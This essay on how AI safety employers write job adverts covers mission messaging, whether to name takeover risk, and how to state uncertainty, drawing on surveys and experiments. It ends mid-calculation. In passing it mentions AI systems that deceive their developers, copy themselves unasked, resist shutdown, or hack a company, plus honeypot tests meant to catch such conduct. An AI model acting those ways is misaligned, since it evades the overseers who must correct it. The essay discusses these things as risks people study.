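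The effects on pay are unlikely to be the same size for AI researchers. A freelancer who bids 44% less for a short job gives up a few hundred dollars at most, while a researcher who accepted 44% less from an AI company could give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The messages in these experiments also described good works unrelated to the task. In AI safety the task itself is supposed to do good, so recruits have more reason to care about the mission and will be more disappointed if the work turns out not to serve it.

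Safety organisations should take the risk of moral licensing seriously even without direct evidence. A researcher who has turned down a lot of money to work on takeover risk may feel entitled to skip the dull parts of an evaluation. An engineer at a company that talks constantly about safety may feel that safety has been taken care of. Both would be doing on a larger scale what List and Momeni saw in short-term workers. But choosing a career for its purpose may also make people more careful, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

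Finally, a message is less persuasive when every employer uses it. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Those that asked for AI skills were more likely than comparable ones to mention benefits such as remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. The paper draws on a theory that applicants learn little about an employer from practices that have become standard in its field. The data concern benefits, but the theory should also apply to missions. If every leading AI company professes to care about safety, a researcher choosing between two of them learns little from either statement and has to look for differences in what they do.

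### Recruits who tell the other company why

In a blog post on 30 November 2026, quoted by Fore, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many had joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He had described this habit at a conference in 2024, saying that recruits write up a list of their reasons. After this happens about five times, he said, the other company gets sick of it and soon has a team doing X too.

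If the account is right, specific practices can attract people in a way that general statements no longer do. Many of these recruits could choose between employers, like the biologists in Scott Stern's study who held several job offers at once. The practices might also do some good outside Anthropic. A rival that has lost five good researchers because it has no safety team has a commercial reason to create one. Anthropic would then lose that recruiting advantage. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the recruit's θ would be the same at both companies, and the recruit would choose based on pay or some newer practice. Amodei presents getting rivals to copy such practices as the reason for adopting them.

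The account can't show how much any practice mattered. Amodei doesn't say how many recruits named one, and "X" could stand for anything from a published safety policy to a research team. He is also the chief executive of the company the recruits have just joined, so they have reason not to tell him they came for the money. Someone who chose Anthropic for the money could also truthfully say that its safety work attracted them, and then tell the rival that this was the reason. The account also leaves out people who preferred another company's practices.

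It is also hard to know why a rival set up a safety team. The company may have been losing recruits, or responding to regulators, customers or its own staff. The companies that received these messages could explain their reasons, but Fore reports only Amodei's account.

Anthropic could learn more if someone outside the company recorded candidates' reasons and competing offers before they decided whether to join, including those of candidates who later turned the company down.

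### Testing two advertisements

A safety organisation that wants to know whether to stress its mission could write two versions of an advertisement and randomly assign each reader to one. It should run both at the same time. If one ran in May 2026 and the other in September, the news in between of AI agents hacking a company could easily have affected applications more than the wording did.

The difficulty is numbers. Suppose 10% of readers apply after seeing the old version, and the organisation hopes that the new one will raise this to 13%. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of readers needed for each version is then about

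n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two application rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With 0.10 and 0.13 this gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 readers per version and 3,540 in all. Few non-profits can find that many suitable people to read an advertisement for one job.

Even a government's experiment can be too small to give a clear result. The Mexican experiment had over 2,000 applicants, but it assigned salaries to whole recruitment sites, of which there were only 106. Although the better-paid sites attracted nearly five more applicants each, on a base of 18, the difference was not statistically significant. Assigning message versions to individual readers, for instance by sending two versions of an email, makes better use of a small audience.

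A small organisation can also measure something other than the number of applications. The table uses the same error rates throughout.

| What the organisation measures | Difference it could detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who apply | 10% against 13% | 1,770 readers per version |
| Share of readers who apply | 10% against 18% | 290 readers per version |
| Applicants' average score on a work test | 0.2 standard deviations | 390 applicants per version |
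| Applicants' average score on a work test | 0.5 standard deviations | 63 applicants per version |
| Which version people prefer when shown both | 70% against 30% | 47 people in total |

Scores on a work test are more useful than a count of applications, because employers care more about the quality of applicants than the number. The markers should not know which version each applicant saw. But the differences in exam results in Zambia were only about 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment with 63 applicants per version would probably miss an effect of that size. Showing both versions to the same people requires far fewer participants, but it measures what they say they prefer, which may differ from what they would do.

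How readers understand the job is the easiest thing to test. An organisation could show each version of the description to 30 or 40 people who resemble its likely applicants, such as former research fellows, and ask them to divide 50 points among the benefits they would expect, much as the Zambian recruits divided their beans. Because the total is fixed, nobody can rate everything highly. If a description is meant to emphasise preventing a takeover but readers give most of their points to salary and prestige, the organisation should rewrite it before anyone applies. It should question people who are not applying, as Deserranno did, because asking about a job's purpose can change who wants it.

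After hiring, organisations should also record which version each recruit saw, which candidates turned down offers, and who is still there two years later. A non-profit that hires four people a year will learn almost nothing from its own records. Ten non-profits with 360 suitable readers each could together detect the rise from 10% to 13%, provided each one randomly divided its readers between a version that stressed the mission and one that did not.

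## Whether to name takeover risk to recruits

An employer that has decided to stress its mission must also decide how to word it. "We work to prevent an AI takeover" and "we work to make AI safe" might describe the same team, but an applicant would picture different jobs. Employers in the field differ in how plainly they mention takeover risk.

### What employers write

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team uses the most direct wording. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that the team "aims to reduce existential risks from AI systems". They add that its members are "bought into" the idea that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it.

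On its careers page, Redwood Research asks for "a deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks". The undated page is about a hundred words long and does not mention takeover, although Redwood researches how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. FAR.AI is similarly general in *Recruiter*, an undated job advert for someone to find "mission-driven talent". In an advert for alignment researchers, which Accel copied to its job board in March 2026, Anthropic begins by saying it wants AI to be safe and beneficial. It asks for people interested in why that could be hard to achieve with systems of human-level ability.

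In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advert with a June 2026 deadline, the British government's AI Security Institute introduces itself as the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI.

| Employer | Aim | Words for the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | "reduce existential risks from AI systems" | "unprecedented and potentially existential risks for humanity" |
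| AI Security Institute | "understanding advanced AI risks and translating that knowledge into action" | "advanced AI risks" |
| FAR.AI | "ensuring advanced AI is safe and beneficial for everyone" | "AI risks" |
| Redwood Research | "ensure the safe development of artificial intelligence" | "potential risks" |
| Anthropic | "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" | Making AI harmless "could be challenging" |

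Only the first row refers to existential risk, and no row contains the word "takeover". Existential risk is broader than takeover risk, since people could also cause human extinction by using AI to design a weapon.

The AI Security Institute has been more specific elsewhere. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert on a public-sector job board, lists "potential loss of control over increasingly powerful AI" after cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and large-scale disruption to society. Another of the institute's adverts offers recruits the chance to model particular loss-of-control scenarios, such as an AI system that deceives the company using it. In an earlier advert, the institute said the risks "are not sci-fi, they are urgent". "Loss of control" includes takeover but sounds more like an engineering fault, which probably suits a government department that also has to recruit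 people who have never considered the subject.

Audience explains only some of this variation. Farquhar and Shah assume that their readers already know how safety teams at AI companies differ from other safety groups. Redwood's readers are probably just as well informed, since few people would find its careers page by accident, yet Redwood names no particular danger. One difference is that Redwood is a small organisation with one purpose, while the DeepMind team has to distinguish itself from colleagues who work on less severe harms.

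### Reasons to name it

One reason to name takeover risk to recruits is honesty. Suppose the leaders of a non-profit choose every project by asking whether it makes an AI takeover less likely, but advertise for people who want AI to be "beneficial". A recruit who hopes to make medical software more reliable might accept, move to a new city, and then learn that reliable medical software will never be a priority. The leaders didn't lie, but they left out something that would have changed the recruit's decision. An employer can check its wording by asking whether a new colleague would feel misled after a month of planning meetings.

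Experiments with other kinds of job have found that plain wording also affects who applies. Farquhar and Shah describe their team's distinctive approach, including its weaknesses, mainly to attract candidates who are enthusiastic about it. Whether this helps depends on how many good candidates it puts off. Suppose an advert naming takeover draws 60 applicants, half of them suitable, while a vaguer one draws 160, a quarter of them suitable. The vaguer advert attracts 40 suitable applicants instead of 30, but staff have to read 100 more applications to find them. Staff may also miss some of the suitable applicants, because suitability is hard to judge from a written application.

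People who share a purpose can also agree on what counts as success. The DeepMind team works on "honeypot" evaluations, which give a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved. Farquhar and Shah do not expect these tests to matter much for current systems or for superintelligence, but think they may matter for the systems in between. A colleague who judged research by whether it improved this year's products would consider this work a waste of money. Someone who feared a takeover might still disagree with it, but would judge it by whether it helped prevent one.

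Farquhar and Shah say that sharing a mission lets their team coordinate in ways that others struggle to. They wrote this while trying to recruit people, and they acknowledge significant disagreement within the team about the details and the best plan.

### What happened at Epoch AI

If an employer does not say whether it is trying to prevent an AI takeover, people will guess. Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI and measures what models can do, learned this in 2025.

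Epoch's launch post three years earlier, *Announcing Epoch*, gave its mission as clarifying when and how "transformative" AI would be developed, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. The stated mission did not include reducing existential risk. But Epoch published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to apply for jobs, and named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator. When a reader worried that publicity about ever larger models might do harm, someone at Epoch replied that the team had dropped a project or cut information at least three times, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Readers who feared a takeover could easily conclude that Epoch did too.

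In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which aims to automate all human work. Many people in the field had considered Epoch a safety organisation and were upset that its former staff now wanted to speed up AI. One critic had thought Epoch existed to reduce existential risk, and learned only that week that Epoch had openly said otherwise. The critic also objected that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known test of mathematical ability.

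Others defended Epoch, saying it had never promised to reduce existential risk and that the mistake was made by those who assumed it had. In early 2023 Epoch had sought donations to last until September 2025, and one participant asked whether an organisation whose views change in the meantime should offer some of the money back, while conceding that the donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

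Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in the discussion that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On social media he put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans at 15%, but he was not very concerned about a violent takeover and on balance favoured faster development. He stressed that these were his own views and that his staff held many others.

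That June he published a fuller account, Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that Epoch's mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, and that Epoch is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. It will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is to inform the public. He also admitted that Epoch had been wrong to disclose OpenAI's funding only to FrontierMath contributors who asked, and promised to tell contributors in future.

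Sevilla pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the safety group Apollo Research. Epoch's mission had therefore attracted both people who wanted to make AI safer and people who wanted it to automate the economy sooner, and both could do the job. This mix may help an organisation that makes forecasts, because readers have more reason to trust a forecast when the people behind it want different things. It would be riskier for an organisation that exists to prevent a takeover, which might train people who then use their skills to bring powerful AI closer.

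The critic admitted that Epoch had been explicit, yet people had still judged it by its funder and by where it advertised. This suggests that a statement somewhere on an employer's website is not enough. An employer that recruits through effective altruist channels but doesn't share the usual concern about takeover should say so in the advert itself.

### Reasons for broader wording

Naming takeover risk may put off people who would do the work well. *Building the field of AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best performers are much more productive than their peers. If so, losing one exceptional applicant could be worse for an employer than having to read a hundred weak applications.

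Many capable people have good reasons other than takeover risk to do the same work. An engineer who protects a model from theft needs the same skills whether the thief is a criminal, a foreign government or another AI system. The engineer's reasons would matter more if the job included deciding what to protect first. So an employer has a stronger case for seeking agreement about takeover risk from people who choose research projects than from accountants or security staff.

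Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that equating AI safety with existential risk can exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. They argue it can also mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who reject predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general. To show how broad the field is, they reviewed 383 papers and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an AI system would accept correction, which is much more closely related to takeover risk.

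Their method made that result likely. They searched databases of mainly peer-reviewed papers for words such as "robust", which engineers apply to all sorts of software, and the search ended in November 2023. They also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the research on takeover appears. The review can't show what share of safety researchers care about takeover, but it does show that many people could truthfully claim "a deep interest in AI safety" without having thought about takeover. Redwood's phrase will therefore filter out few applicants.

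Some of those people distrust the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics used to regard people worried about existential risk like "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A phrase like "bought into" describes members by what they believe, so it will not reassure anyone with that suspicion.

The field's hiring habits make the problem worse. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, the main answers included "being too insular" and "overly theoretical argumentation", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Broader wording in an advert would do little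 to reduce insularity if the employer still hired people it already knew.

Insularity can also damage the research. Transformer describes a paper that compared research on scheming AI with the study of language in apes half a century ago, when researchers who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. The paper warned that safety researchers who fear rogue AI may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. A team whose members all expect a takeover is more likely to make that error than one with a few sceptics.

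But broad wording can gradually change what an organisation does. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns about AI will end up dropping existential risk, which the public ranked last among those concerns in a 2025 poll. The same could happen inside a non-profit. If it recruits people who care about fraud, privacy and children's safety, they will reasonably propose projects on those subjects, and after a few years hardly anyone there may be working on takeover.

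Vagueness in job adverts may be useful. In *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, three Columbia University sociologists, Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal, study adverts for safety jobs. They ask how employers present themselves and describe candidates when so much about the work is undecided, including what counts as expertise. They see the field as a "trading zone" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments work together and exchange people, money and prestige. They argue that the field's ambiguities make this cooperation and exchange easier, and are not signs of immaturity or deception.

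On that view, "AI safety" is useful partly because a professor, an official and a company engineer can all accept the phrase while meaning different things by it. That may be good for the field, but someone deciding whether to take a particular job needs to know what the employer means by it.

### Naming the risk without the philosophy

An employer can name takeover without asking recruits to accept everything that people worried about it tend to believe. Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety at Anthropic at the time, made a similar argument about introductions to effective altruism (EA) in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. He complained that such introductions dwell on moral philosophy, such as whether future people matter as much as those now alive.

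He considered this unnecessary. Like 80,000 Hours, he thought even a 1% chance of extinction from AI was reason enough to work on reducing the risk, and he thought this held under almost any moral view. He used himself as an example, since he gave more weight to people alive today than to those in the distant future and did not really call himself a longtermist. He advised making as few claims as possible, because each one gives listeners another chance to disagree.

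The chance that a listener accepts every claim falls quickly as claims are added. If they have an 80% chance of accepting each one, they will accept both of two claims 64% of the time and all of five claims only 33% of the time. The 80% is invented, and the calculation assumes that accepting one claim doesn't make a listener more likely to accept the next.

Nanda called the remaining claim "really weird" and said newcomers were right to be sceptical of an idea that could change the course of their lives. He also saw a drawback in his proposal. People who learn only that AI is dangerous may not learn the habit of comparing problems, and could fail to move on if something else became more important. Readers objected that his version left out effective altruists with other priorities, and he accepted that this was fair.

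That objection matters less for a job advert, because an employer is describing one organisation, not a whole movement. Leaving out the philosophy may also make the comparison with religion less apt. Asking applicants to care equally about people a million years from now is closer to asking for a creed than telling them that "AI systems might take control from humans", which is a claim about the world that they can dispute.

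### What potential recruits already know

An advert can be brief about takeover only if its readers know the basic argument. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates (2022) said in a talk that the invitations left out risks from advanced AI to avoid attracting only people who were already worried about them.

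Of the 97 people interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, more than half called the argument valid and more than half called it invalid, so a fair number did both. People who had already heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

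Gates asked 55 researchers about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Of those who were not interested, some said the problem was not theirs to solve, and others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. The true level of interest was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. These answers can still help someone writing an advert. A description of one experiment might give readers something specific to work on, while a statement that AI might end civilisation does not.

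Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested knowledge of particular ideas, including "instrumental convergence". This means that systems with almost any goal have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, which is a step in the usual argument about takeover. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has reason to avoid shutdown because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

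Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, but the detailed results contradict this. Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted something close to the idea without being familiar with the term. This is a good reason for an advert to explain the idea and leave out the term.

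Field also found that experts who knew the term were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, and he suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

He tested persuasion more directly by randomly giving each person one of four short readings: a piece by Russell, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about several technologies, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the four clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per reading, so the experiment would have missed anything but a large effect.

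Gates had more success with conversations of up to an hour. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer who had listened to them. But the contrast suggests that an employer should not expect an advert to persuade anyone. The employer can use the advert to let people who are already open to the idea know about the job, and explain the risk in a talk or a call.

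According to Field, Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer material written by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This supports Nanda's advice, at least for technical jobs.

Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. Both studies also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. One Effective Altruism Forum user had found the arguments intellectually convincing since 2022, but wrote that it took the attack to make the risk feel real. More applicants will now have heard that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, and adverts can refer to a real event instead of relying on a thought experiment.

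### Three opening sentences

Imagine a non-profit called Larkfield, with a staff of 20, that tests whether AI models pursue goals of their own. It gives a model an ordinary task, such as tidying a company's files, and checks whether the model also does things that nobody asked for, such as copying itself to another computer. Larkfield's founders started it because they fear an AI takeover. They need an opening sentence for a job advert, and their first attempt is vague:

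> Larkfield works to ensure that advanced AI is safe and beneficial for everyone.

This description is so general that nobody could object to it, and it would suit a university ethics centre, a company that sells content filters or a developer of the models that Larkfield tests. A reader can't tell what Larkfield's staff do or what worries them. Someone concerned about AI takeover might scroll past it, and someone who wants to reduce bias in hiring software might apply and later feel misled.

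The second attempt is alarming:

> AI is about to escape human control and kill us all, and Larkfield is the last line of defence.

This at least names the danger, but it presents a disputed prediction as fact. It also treats takeover and extinction as the same thing, although people might survive a takeover. The claim about Larkfield is worse, because 20 people who test models can't stop anyone from building or releasing one. The sentence would also attract the wrong testers. Most of Larkfield's tests will find nothing, and it needs people who will report that calmly. Someone who joined to save the world from imminent death may be tempted to see odd results as evidence of a plot, much as the ape researchers saw language in their apes' behaviour.

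The third attempt is longer:

> Larkfield tests whether AI models pursue goals of their own, because we think capable models that do could take control of humanity's future. We report our findings to developers and governments so that they can act in time.

The description starts with the work, so a reader who knows nothing about AI takeover still learns what the job involves. It then gives the founders' real reason and marks it as their opinion. The last part explains how 20 people could make a difference, and it keeps the claim modest because developers and governments would have to act. Applicants can check some of this by asking to see a recent report and what the developer did in response.

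The sentence contains no technical terms. "Take control of humanity's future" means the same as "AI takeover", but a security engineer from a bank would understand it immediately. The sentence also doesn't rely on concern for future generations, since a person can want to prevent a takeover for the sake of people alive today.

The founders could widen the pool of applicants again in the next line by inviting people who doubt that a takeover is likely but think somebody should check. These recruits would know what they were joining, and they might be the first to notice when a colleague had mistaken a software bug for deliberate scheming by an AI.

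## How to state uncertainty and disagreement

An advert that names takeover risk will raise doubts among careful readers, and the employer probably shares some of them. The employer may be unsure how likely a takeover is, whether its plan would make one less likely, whether the organisation does more good than harm, and how much one more recruit would add. If the employer writes only "this is an uncertain field", readers can't tell what it thinks about any of these questions.

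The four doubts need separate answers because a person can be confident about one and unsure about another. The Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, addressed three of them. Evan Hubinger estimated the likelihood of catastrophe at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. Jacob Coxon addressed whether the companies do more harm than good when he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". Neither man discussed what one more researcher would add, which a recruit also needs to know.

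### How far specialists disagree

Individual estimates of the danger cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%, Dario Amodei says 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a higher estimate from him, about 50%.

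Surveys give steadier numbers, but those numbers depend heavily on who is asked. All three groups in the table estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI or other causes, although the exact questions differed.

| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
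| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject, before it began | 40–60% | 50% |

The first and third rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the second from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. People who choose to attend an event about extinction, or to make a career of preventing it, are more worried than most. The leaders still disagreed widely, with answers from 5% to 95% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. One commenter thought that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An employer that quotes the median of 25% should therefore say whose answers it summarises.

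It should also say which outcome the number refers to. One of the 59 respondents put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the discussion of the survey, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and gives a 25% chance that it would lead to extinction.

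Specialists disagree just as much about what to do. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that language models usually understand what people mean, so an AI system would take over only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose estimated the probability of takeover at about 1% and worried more about permanent extreme inequality, which she considered about 5% likely.

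The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Six people favoured it and two opposed it. Hubinger, one of the 17, considered it essential for ruling out deception by a model, while others feared that a model's internals might contain nothing a human could understand. Seven people stressed regulation, and two were unenthusiastic about it. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, the answers included supporting the leading AI companies and campaigning for a pause in AI development. A recruit who joins a company or a campaign group could therefore have respected colleagues who think the whole organisation is a mistake.

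McLean warns against reading these counts as votes, because not every topic came up in every interview. Everyone he spoke to took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders are among the most pessimistic in the field. The interviews are also old, but the 2026 survey shows that leaders still disagree about priorities. On average, the 59 leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and 73% wanted to spend more on preventing humans from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AI to match humans at most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted to spend less.

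That last result suggests that it is useful to describe a disagreement within a team by stating what people argue about and what could happen to the job if one side wins. For example, an organisation could write, "Those of us who expect human-level AI by 2032 want to drop long-term research, and the rest don't." A recruit would learn less from "Our staff hold a range of views", because that is true of any workplace.

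### What two employers admit

Anthropic's fullest account of its doubts is *Core views on AI safety*, which it published in March 2023 and still had on its website in July 2026. It describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

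Anthropic says that if the optimistic scenario is true, its safety work matters much less, and it might turn to problems such as misuse and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe training methods and share them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop dangerous AI from being built.

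FAR.AI's slogan about making AI "safe and beneficial for everyone" would fit all three scenarios. A safety researcher who reads Anthropic's version learns that the job might turn out to be nearly unnecessary, or might consist of proving that the company's main product should not exist. A candidate can ask which scenario the interviewer believes in, what evidence would change that belief, and who at the company would decide to sound the alarm.

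The page has weaknesses too. Anthropic gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and it warns that signs of the pessimistic one could be sudden and hard to spot. It acknowledges that safety research could speed up dangerous technology and calls this a difficult trade-off, but doesn't say how it would know if it had got the balance wrong. The page is also nearly four years old. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that automated AI research would lead to a catastrophe as low, but was less confident of this than before. A recruit who read only the 2023 page wouldn't know that, so an employer should date its statement of uncertainty and revise it when its views change.

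Google DeepMind's AGI safety team gives a shorter but more practical account. Farquhar and Shah describe what makes their team different, then say these features are not "unalloyed goods". The team prefers producing evidence to campaigning, and they concede that it would be bad if everyone had that preference. They also think the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to valuable work on present ones. These admissions show candidates who want to campaign, or to fix problems in current models, that another employer might suit them better.

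In a weaker passage of the same post, Farquhar and Shah promise recruits that they "will be doing very impactful work", which nobody can know in advance. A few lines later they claim, more carefully, that for much of the team's work it seems plausible that nobody else would have done it. A candidate can check that by picking one project and asking who else was trying something similar.

Farquhar and Shah also refer readers to earlier answers to common reservations, apparently those in Shah (2025), *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, and say these mostly still hold. Shah listed six goals for the year and guessed that the team would achieve four or five. This is a good way to express uncertainty about a plan, because readers can later compare the forecast with the results. The team has since met at least one of the goals by publishing a roadmap for AGI safety.

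Shah answers questions about whether Google takes AGI safety seriously, whether bureaucracy stifles the work, and whether the team has good enough tools and computing power. He says new recruits should expect to make a significant difference, but notes that an extra person could make the team worse if it grew too fast. He does not discuss whether Google DeepMind makes a takeover more likely by building AGI, which is probably the first reservation someone who fears a takeover will have. Carlsmith addressed this at length when he explained his move to Anthropic, so an employee can discuss it publicly.

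### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Employers may fear that candidates will think less of them for admitting doubt. Psychologists have tested whether people react this way, mostly using official statistics and health information.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who produced it. The table pools all four experiments and gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who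 saw no mention of uncertainty.

| | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the number. Trust in its source fell by only 0.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. The vague statement reduced trust in both by more. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty. The researchers also tested a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Giving a range for the unemployment rate did not significantly change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

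Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that giving a wide range with a forecast did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters. They gave 2,309 people in the UK figures for deaths from COVID-19, either for the past week or for the week ahead. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In a larger experiment on current figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, the vague statement slightly reduced trust in the source as well.

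Research by other teams also suggests that the average effect is small. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (−0.12). An average near zero can hide opposite reactions, though. In the studies covered by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

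These experiments mostly measured trust straight after people read the message, but a recruit will have months to discover what the employer left out. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) came closer to that situation in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, and half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why nobody could be more precise. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone then learned that better research put the figure near 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the single figure, and ended about a third of a standard deviation lower than in the other group.

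The speaker who gave the range lost less trust, even though the true figure was outside the range too. A new employee who learns over lunch that half the team doubts the plan is in much the same position as the people who had heard 60%. However, the announcement was imaginary, and its two versions differed in tone as well as in the numbers.

No one appears to have run such an experiment with job adverts. Takeover risk also differs from unemployment, because statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from their survey, while a range for takeover risk is a matter of opinion. An employer can instead report something it can measure, such as the lowest and highest estimates among its own staff. For doubts that are hard to express as a number, such as whether the organisation does harm, the nearest equivalent to a range is a specific reason for the doubt. "A developer could use our tests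 to make its models more capable" gives the reader a specific risk to assess, while "we may have unintended effects" resembles the vague statements that lost the most trust.

### What one recruit might add

Some candidates will try to calculate their own effect. Suppose that a recruit is considering a project to detect AI models that hide their abilities, and estimates four probabilities, all invented here:

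- There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe if nobody does the project.
- There is a 20% chance that the project bears on the cause of that catastrophe.
- If it does, there is a 5% chance that the project succeeds in preventing it.
- There is a 30% chance that nobody else would have done the project.

Multiplying them gives the chance that the recruit prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened:

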